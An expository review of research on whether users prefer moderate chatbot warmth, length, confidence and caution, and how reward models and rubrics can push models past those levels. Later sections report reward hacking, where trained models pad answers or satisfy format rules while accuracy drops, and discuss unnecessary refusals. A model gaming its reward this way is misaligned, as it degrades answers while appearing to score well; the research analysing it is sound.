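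This design avoids several of the usual problems in detecting a peak. The researchers set the level of warmth themselves, participants didn't compare versions side by side, and the study tested levels on both sides of the best one. The evidence for a fall beyond the peak comes mainly from a fitted curve, but Kirk and colleagues used a cubic, which bends more freely than a quadratic and is less likely to show a false fall. A direct comparison of the versions at 0.5 and 1 would be more convincing. Because each person used only one version, the peak describes the average response, and individual users may have preferred more or less warmth.

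It is also unclear what people disliked at the top of the scale. The steering vector increased humour, displays of emotion and interest in the user, but also claims of lived experience, which a chatbot does not have. A very warm chatbot that made no such claims might have kept its appeal. Kirk and colleagues compare the reaction to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The experiment did not set out to vary agreement, so it doesn't show whether people would come to dislike a chatbot that agreed with everything.

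The appeal of warmth also faded with use. In the first conversation, the warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4, as people grew tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Developers usually collect preferences from brief, single encounters, when warmth is most attractive. A reward model trained on such data will overestimate how much warmth regular users want.

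The level of warmth people liked best was not clearly good for them. Users were also saddest to end the conversations, and most wanted AI companionship in future, when warmth was moderate. A month with the warmer versions did not measurably improve their mental health or social lives. Training that kept a chatbot at the level people like best would therefore also keep it near the level at which they become most attached.

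In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) reported a similar peak for personality in a smaller experiment. They had 150 people plan a day in New York with a chatbot that was low, medium or high on all of the Big Five personality traits. These include agreeableness and extraversion, which cover much of what users experience as warmth. The medium version beat the low one on all six measures, including trust, enjoyment and likeability.

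The decline from medium to high was less clear. The medium version scored higher than the high version on likeability (p = .006) and perceived intelligence (p = .039), but only the likeability result met the researchers' threshold of .017. Enjoyment, trust and the other two measures did not fall reliably. All five traits changed together, so the high version's extra organisation or emotional stability could be as responsible for any decline as its friendliness.

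Rahman and Desai also tested whether people prefer a chatbot whose personality resembles their own. They scored the match as

1 − √(Σ(Pᵢ − Cᵢ)²) / √80,

where Pᵢ is the user's score on trait i, from 1 to 5, and Cᵢ is the chatbot's, set at 1, 3 or 5. The square root of 80 is the largest possible distance, between a score of 1 on every trait and a score of 5 on every trait. This is an ideal-point model in which the user's own personality serves as the ideal. Closer matches went with better ratings. Someone who scores 3.5 on every trait has a match of 0.875 with the medium chatbot, 0.625 with the high one and 0.375 with the low one. If most users score near the middle, the medium chatbot may win partly because it is closest to the largest number of people.

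Ideal levels could also vary with the task. An experiment could test this directly by letting people adjust a chatbot's empathy or formality and recording their final settings in different conversations. Interviews provide weaker evidence, because what people request may differ from what they would choose while using a chatbot. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users, who wanted different kinds and amounts of empathy and more control over when a chatbot expressed it. The interviews do not show that most of them would choose a moderate amount.

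### The GPT-5 personality change

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was more reserved than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Many users complained that it was cold. Less than a day later, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Sam Altman Calls His Own AI Model “Annoying”*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that GPT-5 would become warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that April for being too flattering.

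The revised GPT-5 used phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. The company was thus trying to make the model warmer without making it more sycophantic.

The episode shows that OpenAI believed most of its users wanted a model warmer than GPT-5 but less warm than GPT-4o, and that enough of them disliked GPT-5's colder manner for the company to act within a day. The sequence of one model too warm, the next too cold and a third in between looks like a search for a peak, but it can't show where users' liking peaks, or whether it does. Nobody randomly assigned users to GPT-4o or GPT-5, and the two models differed in much besides their manner. People who complain in public are also not a representative sample of users.

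Some of the anger may have come from losing a familiar companion without warning. At the end of the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and those who did reported much more distress at parting from it. Users who felt the same about GPT-4o might have objected to any replacement, warmer or colder. Altman concluded that ChatGPT needed more customisation for each user, which would make sense if people's ideal levels differ too widely for a single setting.

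### Warmth peaks, but agreement mostly levels off

The experiments support the view that people, on average, like a model more as its warmth increases up to a certain level, and less beyond it. Language models can easily exceed that level, but Kirk and colleagues, who compared 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 with their own five versions, placed the typical 2025 model below it, at about 0.28 compared with 0.5. Warmth and similar behaviour had, however, been rising by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. A reward that always increased with warmth would have made users like such models more at first, and less only once the models passed the best-liked level.

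People's approval of a chatbot rises as it moves from challenging them to affirming them, and then seems to level off. The signs of a decline come from narrower cases, such as when the chatbot also praises people or agrees with their factual errors. No experiment has yet shown that approval generally falls at high levels of agreement when tone is held constant. A reward model that scores agreement highly may therefore correctly predict most users' immediate preferences. If so, the harm comes more from the loss of accuracy and judgement, which users' ratings often don't reflect, than from agreeing more than users like.

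## Do people want a moderate amount of detail, confidence and caution?

Detail is how much an answer explains, and confidence is how sure it sounds. Caution covers warnings, caveats and any help the chatbot withholds. The evidence on these attributes is less direct than that on warmth, because many researchers compared only two levels, and several measured people's accuracy or trust instead of how much they liked the answers.

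### Longer answers usually win

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people talked to 21 language models. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same message, ratings rose more with length than with any of the other eleven features the researchers measured. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, after allowing for which model wrote the answer. The corresponding figures were 3.7 points for relevance to the message and 1.9 for lists and headings.

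These figures can't show whether liking peaks at some length. The analysis fits a straight line to the logarithm of length, so each doubling of an answer's length adds the same number of points. Half of the answers also had 57 words or fewer, so if people like a few hundred words best, most of the data would lie on the rising side of the peak, like the sugar solutions that were too weak to put people off.

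Participants' written comments support this. An automatic search of the comments found that 24 per cent of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while 7 per cent asked for shorter ones. The search missed most such requests, so the true shares are probably higher. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. By extrapolation, someone who asked for shorter answers every time would be roughly indifferent to length. Preferences for length differed consistently from person to person, but each participant had only about six conversations, too few for Chen and colleagues to estimate an individual's preference well.

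Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested much longer answers in *JudgmentBench*. They asked 51 practising lawyers to assess AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting an email to a client or finding the weaknesses in a motion. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer and was told to make each one excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. Length was not among the six, yet the excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3 per cent of the pairs the lawyers compared, the answer meant to be better was the longer one. The lawyers chose it 66.9 per cent of the time.

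To separate length from quality, the researchers reversed which answer was longer. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, with the same instructions on quality but a higher word count. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 of these comparisons. They had chosen the excellent answer in 70.3 per cent of the original pairs but chose it in only 43.7 per cent of the new ones.

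Yang and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much of the original advantage went with length. Let L be the advantage of being longer and Q the advantage of everything else, both in percentage points. The excellent answer's win rate is then

before the reversal: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after the reversal: 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66 per cent of the original advantage. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 44 to 94 per cent.

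The model assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. That would be wrong if the lawyers most liked answers about as long as the excellent ones. In the example above, a lawyer whose ideal was 2,000 words would have rejected the 1,000-word version as too short and the 3,000-word version as too long. But the overlong answers won slightly more often than they lost, despite the instructions to make them worse. So if these lawyers had an ideal length, it was probably longer than a typical excellent answer.

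The original comparisons contain one hint of a decline. When the researchers sorted the pairs into four groups by difference in word count, the longer answer's win rate rose from 64.0 to 67.1 to 70.7 per cent across the first three groups, then fell to 65.7 per cent in the group with the largest differences (roughly a thousand words or more). Each group had only about 380 comparisons, so the five-point fall could easily be chance.

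### Why longer answers are often better

A preference for longer answers can be reasonable, because extra words often carry useful content. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured what language models leave out when told that a user likes short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's typical answer fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical points it included fell from 88 to 70 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro's typical answer fell from 530 words to 152, and its share of decision-critical points fell from 96 to 89 per cent. Both models cut optional points more heavily than critical ones. Most of the loss of critical points was associated with the shorter length itself.

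The new long answers in the legal experiment may likewise have contained more useful analysis than the short ones they replaced, so Yang and colleagues do not call the whole effect of length a bias. For the same reason, correcting a reward model's length bias risks removing part of its preference for complete answers.

But length can also persuade people without helping them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people read explanations of a model's answers, written at three lengths, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when those answers were no more accurate. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, but preference was associated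 with worse scores on the criteria most important for safety.

An experiment by Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, did find an advantage for a middle length, but in people's accuracy and not in their liking. Twenty-four professionals judged whether GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into short, medium and long. They had planted errors in seven. The estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly was:

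| Length of the answer | Answer contains an error | Answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 80% |

People may need enough reasoning to check an answer, but not so much that they stop checking. However, the margins of error overlap. Each question came with only one answer, and seven answers were faulty, so each length had just two or three faulty answers. The errors in the medium-length answers may have been easier to spot. Even the long answers, at up to 150 words, were far shorter than current models often write.

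Friedman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xinyue Chen and co-workers on AI help with note-taking. People preferred more help because it saved them effort, but they did better on a later test after getting an intermediate amount.

### Do experts want less explanation?

Step-by-step guidance that helps a beginner can slow down someone who already knows the subject. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. A common explanation is that the guidance gives beginners a framework for organising new information. Experts already have one, so they spend effort reading the guidance and matching it to what they know.

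The effect is about how well people learn and perform, but it suggests that readers also differ in how much detail they want. A professional baker would find three paragraphs on what yeast does tedious, while a first-time baker might need them. The effect applies only to explanations of what the expert already knows, so the professional may still want pages on how flour quality changes fermentation.

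The legal comparisons seem to show such a difference. Lawyers with up to three years of experience chose the higher-quality answer 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 67.5 per cent for those with 8 to 11 years and 55.7 per cent for those with at least 20. The higher-quality answer was nearly always the longer one.

But 55.7 per cent is close to an even split, so the most senior lawyers did not clearly prefer shorter answers. They may just have paid less attention to the differences the researchers had built in. When lawyers instead scored answers one at a time against a checklist, the higher-quality answer got the better score 64.9 per cent of the time among the least experienced and 50.6 per cent among the most experienced. The same decline with a different method suggests a general disagreement about quality more than a taste for brevity. The least experienced group also had only three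 lawyers, and the most experienced had seven.

Carelessness doesn't easily explain the preference for longer answers either. Lawyers chose the higher-quality answer in 70.8 per cent of the slower half of assessments and 64.9 per cent of the faster half. The opposite pattern would have been more likely if they had been choosing longer answers mainly to avoid reading them. The comparison is only suggestive, because longer answers also take more time to read.

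### A peak for medium uncertainty

The most direct evidence that moderate confidence works best comes from an experiment Xu, Song and Lee reported in 2025. In it, 156 people played Codenames, a game in which players work out which words in a set a short clue refers to. A language model helped them, expressing low, medium or high uncertainty about its suggestions in ordinary words. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether the model's suggestions were more accurate or less accurate.

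The design is well suited to detecting a peak because the researchers tested levels on both sides of the best one and gave each player only one level. The project summary reports which level did best, but not by how much. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 52 players, too few to measure a small difference reliably.

Codenames may also favor a helper that expresses moderate uncertainty. A clue can fit several words, so even a good suggestion is often wrong, and a helper that sounds certain will soon prove overconfident. But one that expresses doubt about every word gives the player little reason to choose one over another. Moderate uncertainty might have no such advantage in a task where most answers are clearly right or clearly wrong.

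Van Schelven's student thesis at Leiden University also used Codenames and found a similar order. Players ranked an assistant with neutral commentary as the most useful, ahead of an optimistic one and a pessimistic one. This is weak evidence that preference peaks at a moderate tone, because the neutral assistant also had the role of an analyst. Players seemed interested in the reasoning behind the hints, so they may have liked its explanations more than its tone.

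Other experiments find no peak. Steyvers and colleagues varied both the length and the confidence of the explanations that people read. The explanations began by saying that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of its answer. According to a summary by UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, people's belief that the answer was right rose with each step up in confidence. The participants were judging whether an answer was correct, not whether they liked it. Still, a contractor who has to pick the more accurate of two answers, and can't check either, has a reason to pick the one that sounds surer.

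### "I'm not sure, but"

An earlier experiment found that an AI system's expressions of doubt can help people while making them trust it less. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. One group saw a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" in half of the answers, another saw an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but", and a comparison group saw no expressions of doubt.

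People who saw the first-person phrases had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal phrases had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

Kim and colleagues compared doubt with no doubt, so their experiment could not reveal a peak. Their results can be reconciled with those from Codenames. If "I'm not sure, but" counts as high uncertainty, it should lower trust, and a milder phrase such as "probably" might have raised it. The stakes may also matter, since a wrong belief about medicine can do much more harm than a wrong guess in a word game.

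In the Chinese study *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* ("Dual effects of uncertainty expression in human-computer interaction", 2025), 547 people discussed a controversial scientific topic with a chatbot that expressed either high or low uncertainty. High uncertainty reduced their trust in the information and its source, and made them see more risk and less benefit in the technology or idea under discussion. But it also led them to write more and continue the conversation for more turns. A developer would conclude from the trust results that people want less uncertainty, but might conclude the opposite from the engagement results.

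### Moderate confidence or accurate confidence?

Preferring medium confidence on every question is different from preferring confidence that matches the chance of being right. The two can look alike when a researcher averages over questions, as the earlier example of easy and hard questions showed.

Kim and colleagues assigned the expressions of doubt at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Their experiment therefore did not test accurate confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites both this experiment and the Codenames study as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy. But the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that even randomly placed doubt can help people, by making them more sceptical, when a system is wrong half of the time.

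Steyvers and colleagues offer better evidence for matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence. They could estimate how likely a model was to be right from the probability it assigned to its own answer. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. When the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The experiment did not measure whether people preferred this wording.

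Interviews suggest that people care whether a chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy, and that overconfidence bothers them more than underconfidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight AI users designs for displaying a chatbot's confidence. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was. They found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, but saw high confidence in a wrong answer as a serious failure. One said it would probably make him stop using AI.

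A small change to the earlier penalty formula shows what this asymmetry implies. Suppose again that a chatbot says it is right with probability s, and that the true chance is p. If the user minds false confidence k times as much as needless doubt, the average penalty is

p(1 − s)² + k(1 − p)s²,

and the best statement is

s = p / (p + k(1 − p)).

When k is 1, the best confidence to state is p. When k is 3, the user would like a chatbot that is right 75 per cent of the time to claim only 50 per cent confidence, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time to claim about 86 per cent. This user wants the chatbot to sound less sure than its accuracy justifies, but still surer about easy questions than hard ones, so a reward that peaked at one fixed level of confidence would fit this user badly.

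The effect of confidence on liking is less clear outside interviews. Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, either with one of several indicators of confidence or sources or with none. The indicators slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator.

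This suggests that users care more about accuracy than displays of confidence when they can tell whether an answer is accurate. Often they can't, as when someone asks about a medicine because they don't know the answer. In those cases, a rating can reflect only their first impression of the answer.

Even accurate displays of uncertainty may not give people a clear idea of how reliable a chatbot is. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, some users read a confidence of 85 per cent as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean that 85 per cent of the answer was right, or that 85 per cent of it came from the cited source. A few changed their interpretation during the interview.

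More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily make people more careful either. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions and AI answers that were correct half the time. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step in its reasoning or for each word.

Word-by-word uncertainty scores made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step didn't, but they led people to do fewer web searches and follow fewer links, so people relied more on the chatbot's own uncertainty scores. None of the displays reliably improved people's answers, possibly because the questions were so hard. Villavicencio and colleagues varied how finely the display broke down the uncertainty, not how uncertain the AI sounded, so their results are not evidence for or against a preference for moderate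 confidence.

### Warnings, caveats and refusals

In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues counted cautionary phrases and caveats separately from phrases in which a model refused a request or described itself as an AI. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference to ratings (0.05 points per standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.16). Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.1 points. In later turns, when people compared two answers from the same model, refusals and disclaimers still lowered ratings by 0.8 points.

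The near-zero result for cautionary phrases has several possible explanations. People might like one or two caveats and dislike more, in which case a straight line fitted to a symmetrical rise and fall in preference would be flat. They might ignore caveats altogether. Caveats might also improve answers to risky questions and worsen answers to safe ones, and the effects cancel out. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by adding zero, one, three and six caveats to the same answer and repeating this for risky and safe questions.

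Cautionary phrases did not make answers seem safer to participants either. Participants gave the answers they had chosen an average safety score of 85 out of 100, the highest among the seven qualities they rated, so most may have seen no need for further warnings. They had previously rated the importance of safety at 80.5, below helpfulness and factual accuracy, both close to 90. The answers came from models available in 2023, and newer models may add fewer or better-placed caveats.

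The penalty for refusals and disclaimers was about 1.2 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics. This is some evidence that the best amount of caution depends on the request. A user may accept that a chatbot won't take sides on abortion, but be annoyed if it won't help with a cover letter.

*Preferred, Not Safer* found that in the clinical comparisons, the answers that won more often tended to do worse on the safety-critical criteria, for both short and long case descriptions. The models made many more mistakes on the longer cases, but they still rarely referred the case to someone else, refused or declined to give a conclusion. People therefore had few cautious answers to choose from, so we can't tell from these comparisons whether they would have rejected a well-placed warning.

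### Is partial help a peak or a second best?

A chatbot can give partial help, between full help and refusal, by offering general information, leaving out the risky part and explaining why. Neither the PRISM analysis nor the clinical comparisons show how people rate partial help. Chen and colleagues, for example, count a flat refusal in much the same way as an answer that opens with "As an AI" and then helps in full.

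Suppose someone asks how to pick a lock. Full help is a set of instructions. Partial help explains how a lock works and suggests calling a locksmith, and refusal gives nothing. The person may be locked out of their own shed, or may be planning to break into a neighbour's. Imagine that onlookers who know the truth score the three responses from 0 to 10:

| Situation | Full help | Partial help | Refusal |
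|---|---|---|---|
| Own shed | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Neighbour's shed | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Average of the two | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Partial help has the highest average, although it is only second best in each situation. A researcher who pooled harmless and harmful requests could therefore find a peak at partial help, even though neither kind of request has one there. The result also depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If only 5 per cent are, full help averages 9.5, partial help 6 and refusal 1.3, so a chatbot that always gave partial help would do much worse than one that always helped in full.

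A chatbot usually can't tell which situation it is in, so partial help can be the best response to a doubtful request. With these scores, partial help is best when the chance of harm is between 40 and 83 per cent. Full help is better below that range, and refusal is better above it. The best amount of caution therefore rises with the chance of harm, much as the best amount of confidence rises with the chance of being right.

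The scores would also depend on who gives them. Someone planning a burglary would rate the full instructions highest, and the neighbour would rate them lowest. Users' ratings of answers to their own requests can show how much an unnecessary refusal annoys people with harmless aims, but not how much caution is right for harmful requests, because the people who might be hurt aren't doing the rating.

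To find out whether people's preference really peaks at partial help, researchers would need to show people all three responses to the same request, one at a time, and report the results for harmless, doubtful and harmful requests separately. There is little reason to expect people to prefer partial help to a full answer when a request is plainly harmless, however well the chatbot explains what it left out.

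| Attribute | Strongest evidence | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Lawyers chose longer answers slightly more often than not, even when the model had instructions to make them worse (Yang and colleagues) | Rising or level over the lengths tested, with no clear peak in liking |
| Confidence | Medium uncertainty did best in a word game (Xu and colleagues), but belief in answers rose steadily with confident wording (UC Irvine) | A peak in one task; elsewhere the best level probably depends on how likely the answer is to be right |
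| Caution | Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings, while caveats made almost no difference (Chen and colleagues) | Falling for refusals and unclear for caveats; the best level probably depends on the chance of harm |

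## Where does the more-is-better assumption enter a reward model?

A reward model doesn't have to assume that more is better. Most reward models are neural networks, which can approximate any continuous curve, and the Bradley-Terry formula allows a score that rises and then falls. With enough comparisons on both sides of the peak, the model can learn it. Real reward models do give nonlinear scores, as shown by the curve that a method called FiMi-RM fits between length and reward.

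A reward that is a weighted sum of features can still have a peak. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends such sums with Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument from 2000 that weighted sums are generally sufficient because the designer can put any curvature into the features. For example, someone who wants moderate detail can define a feature as "closeness to a moderate level of detail" and give it a positive weight.

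These points are correct, but they concern what a reward model could represent rather than what it learns. The more-is-better assumption can still enter through fixed weights on attribute scores, a linear last layer over learned features, or rubrics that mostly reward answers for including things. It can also come from the data, when the training answers lie on one side of the preference peak and the reward model has to extrapolate to the other.

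### Fixed weights on attribute scores

Some reward models score several attributes separately. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers then trained a language model with a linear final layer to output five numbers, one for each attribute. A developer who wants to train on these scores has to reduce them to one, and the usual way is a weighted sum:

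r = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅.

A fixed positive weight suits helpfulness and correctness, because nobody wants a less correct answer. Complexity and verbosity are different, because their scores describe an answer without rating its quality. The guidelines for the earlier dataset *HelpSteer* (2023) asked annotators to place each answer on a spectrum from simple to complex, where a simple answer uses words children can understand. A ten-year-old and a physicist want different points on that spectrum, and perhaps neither wants the far end. But no fixed weight can favour a point in the middle, because a positive weight always favours the more complex of two otherwise equal answers and a negative weight always favours the simpler one.

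Averaging attribute scores with equal weights still assumes that more of each attribute is better. One version of the reward model in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this. With the five HelpSteer2 attributes, an extra point of verbosity would add 0.2 to the average, no matter how long the answer already was.

Separate scores do have an advantage. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict verbosity and helpfulness separately can learn that they are different, whereas one trained only on which answer won may mistake length for quality. The helpfulness score can also restore a peak by itself, since annotators can mark down answers they find bloated. The weights on descriptive attributes do the most damage when they outweigh that judgement.

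A weighted sum also lets a surplus of one thing make up for a lack of another. In a mathematics example from *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training rewarded correctness, format and length control equally, so a wrong answer with the right format and length could score two points out of three. Within five training steps, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8 to 9.0 per cent.

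Weights can also vary with the prompt. The reward model ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), scores responses on 19 objectives, and a second network sets the weight of each. As *reward-lens* (2026) notes, that network responds to the prompt, so ArmoRM could favour long answers to a request for a tutorial and short ones to a yes-or-no question. For any single prompt, however, the weights are constant, so the weighted sum still favours one end of each scale.

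### A linear last layer

Reward models that output only one score usually end in a weighted sum too. The earlier layers turn the answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This restricts the reward less than it might seem to, because a feature can be any function of the text. Let a be the amount of detail. A network could combine two features that stay at zero until they reach a threshold:

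r = max(0, a) − 2 × max(0, a − 5).

Suppose a reward rises by one point per unit of detail up to 5 units and falls by one point per unit after that. A reward model can represent this with one feature for the amount of detail and a second for "too much detail". Training pushes the network to develop the second feature only if annotators have rejected answers for having too much detail.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model whose features people can inspect. Its last layer works on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity using a few active features from a very large set. In the larger version, about 190 of some 65,000 features are active for any one answer. The model multiplies each feature's strength by its weight and adds the results to get the reward. One feature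 with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy.

Each of these features is a linear reward feature, so activating it more strongly always moves the reward in the same direction. The reward could still peak at an intermediate level of a recognisable attribute, such as detail, if a positive feature responded to detail and a negative one to padding. A researcher couldn't tell whether this happens from a list of positive and negative features, and would have to write the same answer at several levels of detail and record the total reward for each.

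Yes-or-no labels have the same limitation. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label whether each text in a preference dataset had each of 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to a reward model's score. Harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, other things being equal. The reward model therefore favours harmlessness, but a comparison of two levels can't reveal a peak.

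Weights can differ between people as well. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, trained one set of features on many people's choices and then fitted separate weights for each new user:

reward for user h = φ₁w₁ₕ + φ₂w₂ₕ + … ,

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the shared features and the w's are that user's weights. About thirty comparisons were enough to fit the weights well.

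The features could in principle include closeness to a preferred level, the idea behind ideal-point rewards. But the main experiments couldn't test this, because the simulated users had no preferred levels. Each user either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, including its length and its number of adverbs. That allows 8,192 possible users, all of whom want as much as possible of the properties they like and as little as possible of the others. After ten comparisons per user, the model predicted about 70 per cent of their other choices. This is good evidence that the model can learn who prefers longer answers, but not that it can learn how long an answer someone wants.

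### Rubrics that reward what is present

Developers increasingly use rubrics for questions whose answers a program can't check. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, and a language model acting as a grader decides whether an answer meets each item. A rubric for the question about bread might require that the answer "states that yeast feeds on sugars" and "explains the role of gluten". According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the standard reward is a weighted sum of these yes-or-no verdicts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

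An answer gets credit for each item only once, so explaining gluten a second time doesn't raise the score. But each additional item the answer meets adds to the total, so a longer answer that covers more ground tends to score higher. Irrelevant or false material doesn't lower the score unless an item forbids it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes replacing each verdict with the grader's estimated probability that the answer meets the item, and proposes clipping very high and very low scores. These methods can make the reward level off, but they don't make it fall when an answer contains too much.

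*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much rubrics favour adding things. It classifies 12,956 rubric items for 500 medical prompts. Items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Items that require the absence of something, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6 per cent. In HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the split was 76.1 to 22.5 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because it is easy to list what a good answer should include, but hard to list every way an answer can become bloated, misleading or subtly false.

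They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on such rubrics with a reliable grader. Three leading language models later rated its answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Presence items met | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence items met | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Average length in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
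| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. The largest gain of any category was on items requiring a safety disclaimer, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, so the training increased caution as well as length.

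Longer answers met more presence items but not more absence items. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, the correlation between length and items met was 0.525 for presence items and −0.005 for absence items. They stress that these correlations don't prove that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline in quality. No people rated the answers, and the judges' instructions may have exaggerated the decline by requiring a long list with several errors to score lower than a shorter, accurate answer.

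A later experiment gives better evidence about the cause, because it changes the reward. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, compare the standard rubric reward to recall in a search engine, the share of relevant results that it finds. They added a measure of precision, the share of sentences in the answer that are both necessary and correct. With equal weight on the two, the reward is

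2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a ten-sentence answer meets eight of ten rubric items and has eight useful sentences. Recall and precision are both 0.8, so the reward is 0.8. A thirty-sentence answer meets nine items but has nine useful sentences. Its recall is 0.9 and its precision is 0.3, so the reward is 0.45. The standard reward would favour the longer answer.

Training with the new reward produced answers that were as complete as those from the standard reward but up to 2.6 times shorter. An automated judge that was not given the rubrics preferred them to the original model's answers 68.0 per cent of the time, compared with 10.6 per cent for answers from the model trained on the standard reward. The model trained on the new reward also did better than the original under differently worded judging instructions. The standard reward's lack of a penalty for unnecessary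 and false content therefore explains much of the damage, at least for a small model assessed by automated judges.

Rubrics don't always make answers longer. Training with the rubrics in *Health-SCORE* (2026) cut the average answer from 683 to 364 tokens (words or parts of words). The graders in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) rewarded the items an answer covered, not simply its length. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, but a group of writers who averaged about 520 characters scored nearly the same (0.868) as a group who averaged about 230 (0.875). Such a reward lengthens answers only when adding text is the easiest way to cover more items.

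### Training answers on one side of the peak

The data can create the same problem without any rubric or attribute score. Suppose that an answer with an amount a of some attribute, from 0 to 10, has a true value of

10a − a².

The value rises from 0 at a = 0 to 25 at a = 5, then falls back to 0 at a = 10. The training answers are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and the developers fit the best straight line to their values:

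r = 2.67 + 6a.

This line correctly ranks every pair of answers between 0 and 4, both in training and in new comparisons, because more really is better in that range. Its held-out accuracy, the share of correct rankings on comparisons kept out of training, is therefore perfect, and we can't use it to detect the peak. But the line keeps rising past the peak at 5. A language model that maximises it will produce an answer with a = 10 if it can. That answer is worth 0, while the average training answer was worth about 14.7.

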